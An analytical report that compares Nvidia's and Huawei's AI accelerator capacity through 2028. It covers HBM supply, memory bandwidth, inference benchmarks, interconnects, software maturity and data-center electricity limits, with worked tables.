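> gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
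| Compute produced | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The gap in usable HBM depends on both the number of wafers and the share of them that ends up as working memory in finished accelerators. Epoch AI expects the gap to shrink as Chinese makers start many more wafers and improve their yields. On that forecast, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM by 2028, up from 120,000 in 2026.

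Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's accelerators will have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026. Nvidia's average accelerator that year is worth 3.9 H100e, and its two main products, the B300 and Rubin, each have 288 gigabytes. Huawei's 950DT is worth 0.5 H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that most 950DTs will have 96 gigabytes. Dividing compute by memory gives Nvidia a 2.6-fold advantage, close to Epoch AI's figure. The advantage grows to 9-fold by 2028, mainly because Rubin Ultra would be much faster than the B300 and have slightly less memory.

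If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2026, Nvidia's lead in compute would shrink from about 200-fold to 2.7-fold. With equal memory in 2028, Nvidia would still have 9 times as much compute. Without that assumption, the 2028 gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth than in compute, at 32-fold.

Memory would still limit the number of accelerators Huawei could make in 2028, as Epoch AI's estimates assume. But each extra gigabyte would add only a ninth as much compute for Huawei as for Nvidia. Huawei could narrow that difference by putting less memory on each accelerator, as Nvidia may do with Rubin Ultra, but it would then need more processor dies for the same amount of memory. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced processor wafers will grow less than twofold, from 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. CXMT's HBM wafers would grow elevenfold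 over the same period, so processor dies could eventually replace memory as the scarcest part.

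## Does counting operations per second measure the right thing?

When a large model generates text, chips often spend most of their time reading data from memory, and H100e does not measure how fast they can do this. Two chips with the same H100e can therefore differ greatly in how many users they can serve, and a country's share of the world's compute can depend on which chip specification the forecaster uses.

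### Why memory limits text generation

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each one, a multiplication and an addition. Arithmetic intensity describes the balance between the two kinds of work:

> arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved between memory and processor

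At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, so generating text for a single user has an intensity of about 2 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, or about 590 operations per byte. With one user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Every chip thus has two upper limits on its speed, and the lower one applies:

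> limit from throughput = operations per second ÷ operations per token
>
> limit from bandwidth = bytes per second ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits must perform 140 billion operations and read 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. The table compares an H100 with an H20, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit throughput (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 |
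| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Limit from throughput (tokens per second) | 14,100 | 2,100 |
| Limit from bandwidth (tokens per second) | 48 | 57 |

For one user, the H20 would be about 20% faster than the H100, even though it counts as only 0.15 H100e.

Operators raise arithmetic intensity by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to produce a token for every user in the batch. By this simple calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and the H100 at about 295. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users.

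But the chip may run out of memory before it gets that far. It has to store a record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache, and read it again for every token. For a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, 8,000 tokens of conversation take up about 1.3 gigabytes at 8 bits. Once the parameters are loaded, an 80-gigabyte H100 has room for seven conversations of that length and a 96-gigabyte H20 has room for 19. The H100 could then generate at most about 300 tokens per second in total, and the H20 about 800.

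Nvidia's H200 shows the same effect in a real product. It has the same processor die and throughput as the H100, so it also counts as one H100e, but it has more memory (141 gigabytes) and more bandwidth (4.8 TB/s). *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 serves Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Its bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so the extra memory, which makes room for more users, probably accounts for the rest of the speedup.

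### How many H100s is an H20 worth?

The US export rules of October 2023 limited the arithmetic throughput of chips sold to China but not their memory bandwidth. Nvidia therefore reduced the H20's arithmetic throughput and kept its memory fast.

Operators usually spread a large model over several chips, which leaves more room for KV caches. The next table gives upper limits for eight-chip servers running the same model. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. The figures are for chips running at their full ratings and count only the arithmetic done with the parameters.

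| Workload | Eight H100s (output tokens per second) | Eight H20s (output tokens per second) | One H20 equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for one user | 380 | 460 | 1.2 H100s |
| Generating text for as many users as fit | 18,200 | 16,900 | 0.93 H100s |
| The same, plus processing 5% of each prompt | 18,200 | 12,100 | 0.66 H100s |
| The same, plus processing the whole prompt | 12,600 | 1,900 | 0.15 H100s |

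H100e is accurate for the last workload, because processing prompts takes so much arithmetic, but it is far off for the others. The 5% case resembles the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and resend most of the same text at each step. A server that keeps the KV cache can skip the text it has already processed. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95% of the input can be reused this way in *AgentX*, a benchmark built from real coding sessions.

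The H20s that China bought legally add up to only 224,000 H100e, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. Measured by bandwidth, all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count would equal more than 2 million H100s instead of 463,000. Measuring by bandwidth hardly changes the figures for Nvidia's newer chips, such as the B200, which is worth 2.5 H100s by operations per second and 2.4 by bandwidth. Counting only operations per second therefore understates China's capacity to serve models by much more than it understates America's.

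Counting operations per second is a better guide to training capacity. Training processes many tokens in parallel, as prompt processing does, so it performs many operations for each byte it reads from memory. A million H20s would train a model far more slowly than a million H100s.

### Have memory bandwidth and capacity kept up?

Epoch AI's 2023 study of accelerators, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, found that memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and memory capacity about every four years, while throughput doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. If the gap kept widening, bandwidth would limit a growing share of chips' work, and forecasts in H100e would become less useful.

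Nvidia's flagships have not followed that trend:

| | First sales | Memory bandwidth | Doubling time | Memory capacity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2022 | 3.35 TB/s | – | 80 GB | – |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | 8 TB/s | 1.7 years | 180 GB | 1.8 years |
| Rubin | August–October 2026 | 22 TB/s | 1.2 years | 288 GB | 2.7 years |

From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 6.6-fold in just under four years, doubling every 1.4 years. The older trend would have given Rubin about 6.5 TB/s, less than a third of its actual bandwidth. Part of the difference is because the older study averaged over dozens of chips, many of them cheaper models with slower memory. Nvidia also increased the number of HBM stacks from five on the H100 to eight on Blackwell. Rubin still has eight, so its gain over Blackwell comes from faster memory.

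Bandwidth has roughly kept pace with 8-bit throughput on these chips. The H100 can perform about 590 operations for each byte it reads, and the B200 about 620. For Rubin the figure is between 530 and 790, depending on its 8-bit throughput. Three chips from one company are a small sample, but bandwidth also appears to be keeping up across the whole installed base. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and its compute 3.4-fold.

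Memory capacity is growing more slowly. Rubin has no more memory than its predecessor, the B300. If Rubin Ultra went on sale at the end of 2027 with only 192 gigabytes, the low end of the reported range, capacity would have doubled every 4.1 years since the H100, close to the older estimate. Epoch AI still expects Rubin Ultra's bandwidth to rise to about 31 TB/s, with a range of 22 to 41. A forecast that assumes capacity and bandwidth grow together could be wrong about either one.

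### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by how well they can serve AI models, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The unit is one GB300, the version of Nvidia's B300 sold in racks of 72. The index measures performance on agent workloads, which now matter a great deal for demand. A single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to usage data cited by Nvidia.

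An earlier Epoch AI calculation, published in May 2026, shows how such a model can work. It estimates how fast a rack of 72 GB200s, an earlier Blackwell product, can serve Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The calculation adds up the arithmetic and the memory reading separately and assumes that the rack does both at once, so the slower one sets the pace:

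> arithmetic time = 1.5 milliseconds × number of users
>
> memory time = 869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × number of users

The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read all the parameters 1,000 times, once for each output token, and the same reads serve every user in the batch. Up to about 870 users, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so bandwidth sets the limit. Above that number, arithmetic throughput sets the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, this change happens at only 130 users, because the arithmetic grows faster than the reading as prompts get longer.

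The weights given to bandwidth and throughput in such a model therefore depend on the length of the prompts and the number of users. More generally, *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that the ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth and to capacity vary substantially between types of agent and model designs.

Epoch AI checked the May calculation against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model. Chips reached about 65% of their rated throughput but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, a figure that also absorbs time spent on communication between chips. These corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. They also make bandwidth the limit in many more cases, since the switch to throughput would come at several thousand users instead of 870. (Some operators use a small second model to guess several tokens ahead, which reduces the reading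 and brings the switch forward again.)

Prompt length mattered much more than these corrections. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, even though the number of H100e is the same in both cases.

The November index produces similarly large differences between chips. A GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit throughput but about 25 times its capacity for serving agents, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The B300 has nearly the same silicon as the GB300, but a B300 in an ordinary eight-chip server has about half the capacity of a GB300 in a 72-chip rack.

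Memory helps explain such large gaps. Kimi K2.6's parameters, for example, take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for KV caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves 280 gigabytes per chip, 16 times as much. Each chip in the rack also has to read only 7 gigabytes of parameters for every token it generates, while each H100 has to read 62 gigabytes.

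Measured results support the direction of the index, though not its exact size. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each GB300 served 57.5 coding agents at once and each H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold gap, even though the H200 has better memory than the H100. A chip that can barely fit the model does very badly on this kind of test, so a smaller model could give a much smaller ratio.

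*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used this index and chip sales data to find that the world's capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Serving capacity per H100e therefore rose about 77% (4.6 ÷ 2.6). Some of that gain probably won't recur. Moving from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks brings a large one-time gain, much as moving to a smaller number format does, so growth should slow once most new chips are in racks. In May, before the index existed, Epoch AI expected serving capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

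The index is harder to apply to countries than H100e. A forecaster has to know how the chips are installed as well as how many there are, because the same chip scores nearly twice as high in a rack. This is especially hard to find out for smuggled or rented chips. Because the index is based on agents, it is also the wrong unit for comparing how large a model each of two countries could train.

### Nvidia and Huawei by bandwidth

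Huawei's position looks better in bandwidth than in throughput. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in throughput | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Nvidia's lead in bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |
| Huawei's output, in H100s' worth of bandwidth | 0.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by bandwidth | 1.4% | 3.2% |

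In 2026 the bandwidth gap is slightly smaller than the 73-fold gap in usable HBM, because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's. By 2028 Nvidia should have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei, since Rubin Ultra uses much faster memory. The size of that advantage is uncertain. If Rubin Ultra made up all of Nvidia's output, Epoch AI's range for the chip's bandwidth would put the 2028 bandwidth gap between about 23-fold and 42-fold.

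These figures leave out most of what Huawei will make in 2026. Adding the 950PR, the foreign stockpile and smuggled memory brings its output to the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, compared with roughly 20 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's lead in bandwidth is therefore about 18-fold, around a third smaller than its 26-fold lead in H100e.

Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit throughput per dollar, but the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price, so both comparisons depend on the $20,000 guess.

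### Links between chips

Large models run on many chips at once, and the links between them can become the bottleneck. Within one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all are sending at full speed. Between racks, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes per second. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, so it depends on the slower links too.

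Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 spans 16 racks and connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, each at 400 gigabytes per second. On paper, the whole system has 307 H100e and 49 terabytes of memory, compared with about 180 H100e and 20.7 terabytes for a GB300 rack. It uses more than five times as many chips as the GB300 rack, so it doesn't help with a chip shortage. But it lets a Chinese company with enough Ascends run a model too big for a small server.

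The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and will connect up to 8,192 chips. Huawei's figures imply that each chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into the shared network, slightly more than a Blackwell. Data may reach a distant chip more slowly than that, because it passes through several layers of switches, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements that show how often this happens.

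The SuperPoD may be better suited to models that consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Many recent models work this way. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and read. The messages between chips are tiny, so the capacity of the links matters less than how quickly each chip can send and receive them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's engineering could narrow the real performance gap, but finds too little evidence from actual use to conclude that it closes the gap.

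### Software and realised performance

The same hardware can perform very differently depending on its software. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests of two open-source serving programs on a GB300 rack, with each user receiving about 35 tokens per second. Each GPU generated 1,920 tokens per second with vLLM and 9,228 with SGLang. That 4.8-fold difference is larger than the B300's 4.5-fold advantage over the Ascend 950 in 8-bit throughput. The test result comes from one setting, though, and developers update both programs often.

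Output also depends on how an operator uses the software. An operator that promises fast responses has to serve fewer requests at once, so it gets far fewer tokens from the same chips. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, tested Nvidia's Rubin rack in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies reports that the rack generated 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at once, but each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests, the rack generated 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161.

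Better storage can also raise output without adding chips. WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran coding agents on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours. Without extra storage for KV caches, 60% of the prompt processing repeated work the server had already done. Adding shared flash storage raised output per GPU 3.7-fold. WEKA sells data storage, so it had a commercial interest in that result, but the amount of repeated work makes a large gain plausible.

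The main public benchmark has no comparable independent tests of Huawei's systems. Quilici and colleagues tested Nvidia and AMD chips in August 2026. By November, SemiAnalysis had added chips from Google, Amazon and OpenAI (Chen, Shan and Gao, *AWS Challenger*, 2026), but not Huawei's Ascend. Forecasters can compare the Ascend's specifications with Nvidia's, but they have to guess how much of the Ascend's specified performance Chinese users actually get.

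The available evidence suggests that Huawei's chips achieve a smaller share of their rated throughput than Nvidia's do. Huawei first released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This was a single attempt, and training is a harder test than serving a finished model. If Huawei's customers got half the share of their chips' rated throughput that Nvidia's customers get, Nvidia's 26-fold lead in 2026 would in effect be 52-fold.

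That handicap may not last. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, so they have good reason to improve CANN, and Huawei has open-sourced many of its components. Amazon's Trainium chips are an encouraging precedent. Chen and colleagues write that software used to be an enormous problem for Trainium, but in their November tests the third generation beat every chip except Rubin on performance relative to cost.

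Better software can speed up chips that a country already owns, while a faster chip design improves only new purchases. If a country's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, software that doubles the performance of every installed chip equals about seven months of growth. For a country cut off from new chips, whose stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, the same doubling equals about 20 months of growth.

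## When do energy efficiency and electricity limit a country's compute?

Accelerators need electricity for their own circuits, for the servers around them and for cooling. A country's power supply therefore puts an upper limit on its compute, as its supply of chips does, and the lower limit applies:

> limit from chips = accelerators × H100e per accelerator
>
> limit from power = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator × H100e per accelerator

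Facility power is the most electricity the whole site can draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, the part that reaches the computing equipment. Power per accelerator includes a share of the power used by everything else in the racks, such as ordinary processors and network switches.

Energy efficiency, or compute per watt, affects a country's compute only when electricity is the limit. If a country has more electricity than its chips can use, halving the power those chips draw would lower its electricity bill but add no compute.

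### What one gigawatt can run

SpaceX has disclosed both the number of chips and the power of a large cluster, which few companies do. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, cites a company filing that lists about 110,000 Blackwell GB200s and 210 megawatts for the first cluster there, or 1.9 kilowatts per GB200. Epoch AI interprets this figure as covering only the servers. Its *Methodology* adds 14% for other IT equipment, which brings the total to 2.2 kilowatts per GB200.

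A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators needs more power, drawing about 190 kilowatts in its power-saving setting and 230 at full power, according to Hashrate Index. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives the same range. NVIDIA lists the rack's 8-bit throughput as 1,260 petaFLOP/s, or 17,500 teraFLOP/s per accelerator. One Rubin therefore equals 8.8 H100e, the top of the range consistent with Epoch AI's 4-bit figure. SemiAnalysis agrees, putting Rubin's throughput without sparsity at about 3.5 times the GB200's.

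| | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| IT power at a PUE of 1.2 | 833 MW | 833 MW |
| IT power per accelerator | 2.2 kW | 3.0–3.6 kW |
| Accelerators | 383,000 | 229,000–277,000 |
| H100e per accelerator | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Compute | 970,000 H100e | 2.0–2.4 million H100e |

Rubin provides at least twice as much compute per gigawatt, with fewer accelerators. The upper figure for Rubin assumes that the power-saving setting does not reduce speed, which is unlikely.

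NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, which would give an even higher figure of 3.5 million H100e per gigawatt. That count relies on power management software, which fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, according to *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). Without the extra GPUs, the figure falls to about 2.5 million, close to the table's figure. The software can't make the chips draw less power at full speed, though. The site would have 2.5 kilowatts for each Rubin and its supporting equipment, while the GPU alone reportedly needs up to 2.3 kilowatts. Such a site may work well for serving users, whose demand fluctuates, but in a large training run most of the chips are heavily loaded at the same time.

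PUE matters less than the choice of chip. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more. The Blackwell site would have 1.07 million H100e at a PUE of 1.09 and 810,000 at 1.44. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, a little above these operators' yearly averages, because cooling takes more power on hot days. Since PUE can't fall below 1, better cooling could add at most 20% to the compute of a site with a PUE of 1.2.

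### How fast efficiency improves

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's 2023 study of accelerators found a doubling every three years, or about 26% a year, using 32-bit throughput. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies efficiency by 5.4 and the slower one by 3.2.

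Adding Rubin extends the data to 2026, but the result depends heavily on the number format. The next table shows each chip's throughput without sparsity divided by its rated power, which is about 700 watts for the H100 and 2,300 watts for Rubin.

| Number format | H100, 2022 (teraFLOP/s per watt) | Rubin, 2026 (teraFLOP/s per watt) | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2-fold | 5% |
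| 8-bit | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.7-fold | 29% |
| Fewest bits each chip supports | 2.8 (8-bit) | 15.2 (4-bit) | 5.4-fold | 54% |

At 16 bits, efficiency has hardly improved in four years. Nvidia has put most of Rubin's extra capacity into formats with fewer bits, so the chip is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, compared with twice as fast for the H100. The relevant figure for a forecast in H100e is 29% a year, somewhat below Rahman's trend.

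Rubin's power rating is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* says that Nvidia raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to make the chip faster. If Rubin could reach its listed throughput on 1.8 kilowatts, 8-bit efficiency would have grown 37% a year since the H100.

### Why claims for Rubin range from 2-fold to 30-fold

Published comparisons of Rubin with Blackwell show much larger efficiency gains than the ratings imply. Most of these comparisons measure tokens generated per watt on a particular task, and the result depends on the task, the response speed and the age of the software.

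In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that Rubin racks generated ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 racks when running DeepSeek's R1 model. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that the GB200 results dated from 2025, and compared CoreWeave's Rubin data with up-to-date GB300 results. Rubin's lead was about 2-fold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, about 4-fold at 200 and 5.4-fold at 300.

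The 5.4-fold figure is SemiAnalysis's calculation, not a claim by Nvidia. It comes from the fastest setting the GB300 could reach, where the system served very few users. The article's introduction names the GB200 as the older system, but its detailed results show that the GB200 couldn't reach that speed. SemiAnalysis hasn't verified CoreWeave's data, which came from a pre-production rack.

Nvidia's own comparisons use AI agents. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports more than ten times the throughput per watt of the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. The small print under the chart explains much of the gap:

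| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second, and the GB300s apparently reached that speed only with one request per accelerator. Each GB300 drew about 1.25 kilowatts, well below the 2 kilowatts per chip implied by SpaceX's filing for a cluster of the same chips. The 11-fold advantage applies to a company that needs this model at this speed, but it would probably shrink if users accepted slower output.

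According to the same announcement, Rubin has up to twice the GB300's training performance per GPU. A Rubin GPU also needs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power, so the gain in performance per watt is at most about 1.5-fold so far. Software written for the new chip should increase this gain.

The largest claim, that Rubin is up to 30 times as efficient as the GB300, comes from Nvidia's August test of coding agents using DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. Nvidia also says that the GB300 is up to 15 times as efficient as the Hopper generation on that model. Hopper chips don't support 4-bit arithmetic and usually come in eight-chip servers instead of 72-chip racks, so the 15-fold gain includes the effects of a new number format and rack design as well as the new chip. The two claims can't be multiplied to compare Rubin with Hopper, because the maximums may occur at different response speeds. The product would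 be a 450-fold gain, whereas Rubin's rated 8-bit efficiency is 2.7 times Hopper's.

Nvidia says it quadrupled the GB200's tokens per megawatt on DeepSeek R1 in three months through software alone (张, *Rubin备受期待之际，英伟达持续优化Blackwell，GB200能效三个月翻4倍*). Comparing a new chip with last year's results for the old one therefore overstates the new chip's advantage, because software has since improved the old one too.

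### Rated power, average draw and grid capacity

Forecasters often know how much power a site has but not which chips it contains, so they have to find out what the power figure includes. SpaceX's first cluster in Memphis needs 210 megawatts for its servers alone and 239 megawatts for all its IT equipment. With cooling, it would need 290 to 335 megawatts at Epoch AI's usual PUEs.

The capacity in a grid contract is usually higher still. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, defines it as the maximum power a data center requests from its utility, including a safety margin. The IEA notes that operators often request more than they initially need and fill the building gradually.

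Figures for a finished site can cause the same error. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists Colossus 2 as operating with a capacity of 1,563 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power now and will have 1,531 in early 2027. Treating Cleanview's figure as current IT power would give 1.84 million H100e instead of 1.11 million.

AI servers draw less than their rated power on average, and the gap depends on the work they do. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. In their main projection for 2030, servers are 80% utilised when training and 20% utilised when answering users. If power rises linearly with utilisation, a server would average 84% of its rated power when training and 36% when answering users.

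That difference can throw off an estimate based on electricity bills by more than a factor of two. A site whose computing equipment uses 1 terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in a year, an average of 114 megawatts, has about 160,000 H100e if it trains models on GB200s and about 370,000 if it serves users.

Satellite images avoid this problem, because cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could draw, rather than its actual draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that four-fifths of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking Blackwells for Rubins would cause a larger error. Adding up known sites also leaves out much of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the total in early December 2026, with an interval from 30 to 79%.

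### What the electricity projections assume

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory both updated their projections in 2026. The projections cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work.

| | IEA | Berkeley Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Area | World | United States |
| Recent consumption | 485 TWh (2025) | 192 TWh (2024) |
| Central projection for 2030 | 950 TWh | 649 TWh |
| Range for 2030 | – | 521–843 TWh |
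| Share of all electricity in 2030 | about 3% | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |

The central projections are hard to reconcile. The IEA expects the world's data center electricity consumption to grow by 535 TWh, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 950 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab expects growth of 457 TWh in the United States alone. If both were right, all other countries together would add only 78 TWh in six years, despite the building boom in China and the Gulf. The low end of Berkeley Lab's range fits the IEA's total much better, because consumption outside the United States could then nearly double.

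The forecasts probably conflict mainly because they treat shortages differently. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) says that bottlenecks in energy and technology have kept its central projection close to the previous year's 945 TWh, published in IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, even though investment has soared. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers and accelerators that the industry expects to ship by the power each one uses. They don't model future changes in supply chains or grid power availability, so their result is closer to the electricity that planned equipment would need than to what utilities will be able to deliver.

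The IEA and Berkeley Lab also treat efficiency differently. The IEA includes a high-efficiency scenario. It estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that new uses such as agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Berkeley Lab bases its estimate on the number of chips and their wattage, not how much they compute, so a chip that is twice as fast at the same wattage doesn't change the result.

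For that reason, the range for electricity says little about the range for compute. Smith and colleagues tested their assumptions one at a time:

| Change from the central projection | US data centers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI accelerators | 578 TWh |
| 15% more chips like Google's TPUs | 664 TWh |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Servers that answer users are busier and use more power when idle | 782 TWh |

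The last change affects electricity the most, but the number of chips stays the same, so the country's compute in H100e doesn't change. According to Energy Central, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gives a similar range for 2030, 9 to 17% of US electricity, which is 60% above its 2024 range.

Electricity projections can still serve as a check on forecasts of compute. The IEA expects electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. If efficiency improves 40% a year, that would support about 16 times as much compute. If the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would grow 98-fold over the same period. Efficiency would have to double every year for that much compute to fit within the IEA's projection. A forecaster who extends the trend in chip sales to 2030 and accepts the IEA's figure therefore has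 to explain where the extra efficiency comes from.

Estimated compute is already growing faster than electricity use and efficiency gains would imply. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. Combined with a 40% gain in efficiency, that would mean 2.1 times as much compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The IEA's satellite tracking is closer to Epoch AI's estimate. It shows the capacity of AI data centers more than tripling in 18 months, or growing at least 2.1-fold a year, which implies about 2.9-fold growth in compute with the same efficiency gain. Some of the gap is probably due to new chips that are waiting for installation or running well below full power.

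### Horinger and Colossus 2

The usual argument about China is that chips, not electricity, limit its compute, so the poor efficiency of Huawei's accelerators matters little. Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's campus in Horinger, which they compare with SpaceX's Colossus 2, provides a way to test this argument. Colossus 2 has more compute than any other data center in the world, although Amazon's New Carlisle site has slightly more IT power.

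| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100e per megawatt | 480 | 1,175 | 2.5 |
| Accelerators | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, or 3 to 13% across Cottier and Bye's 90% interval. Horinger is 2.5 times less energy-efficient, and the rest of the 14-fold gap comes from its lower power use.

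Huawei's Horinger data center could apparently use more electricity than it is expected to. The cooling equipment on its four AI buildings could support 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that only 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. That lowers the expected total to 216 megawatts once the fourth building opens, around the end of December. Empty racks are hard to reconcile with a power shortage, but they don't by themselves prove a chip shortage, because customers may be slow to arrive.

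Horinger would need about 630,000 Ascend 910Cs to use as much power as Colossus 2. That is more than two-thirds of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, and they would provide only 40% of Colossus 2's compute. If Huawei halved the power each 910C draws, Horinger would use 85 megawatts less, but its compute would stay at 81,000 H100e.

DeepSeek's plans also suggest that chip supply is a tighter limit than electricity. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These chips would need roughly 285 megawatts of IT power, less than a third of what Colossus 2 has, but 160,000 is half the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

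Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, may even be less efficient. Epoch AI projects that a building full of 950DTs will open at the Horinger campus in early 2028, adding 37,000 H100e while using 135 megawatts. That is about 40% less 8-bit compute per megawatt than the campus's present chips provide. A company short of memory has little choice but to make that change, though one short of electricity would hesitate.

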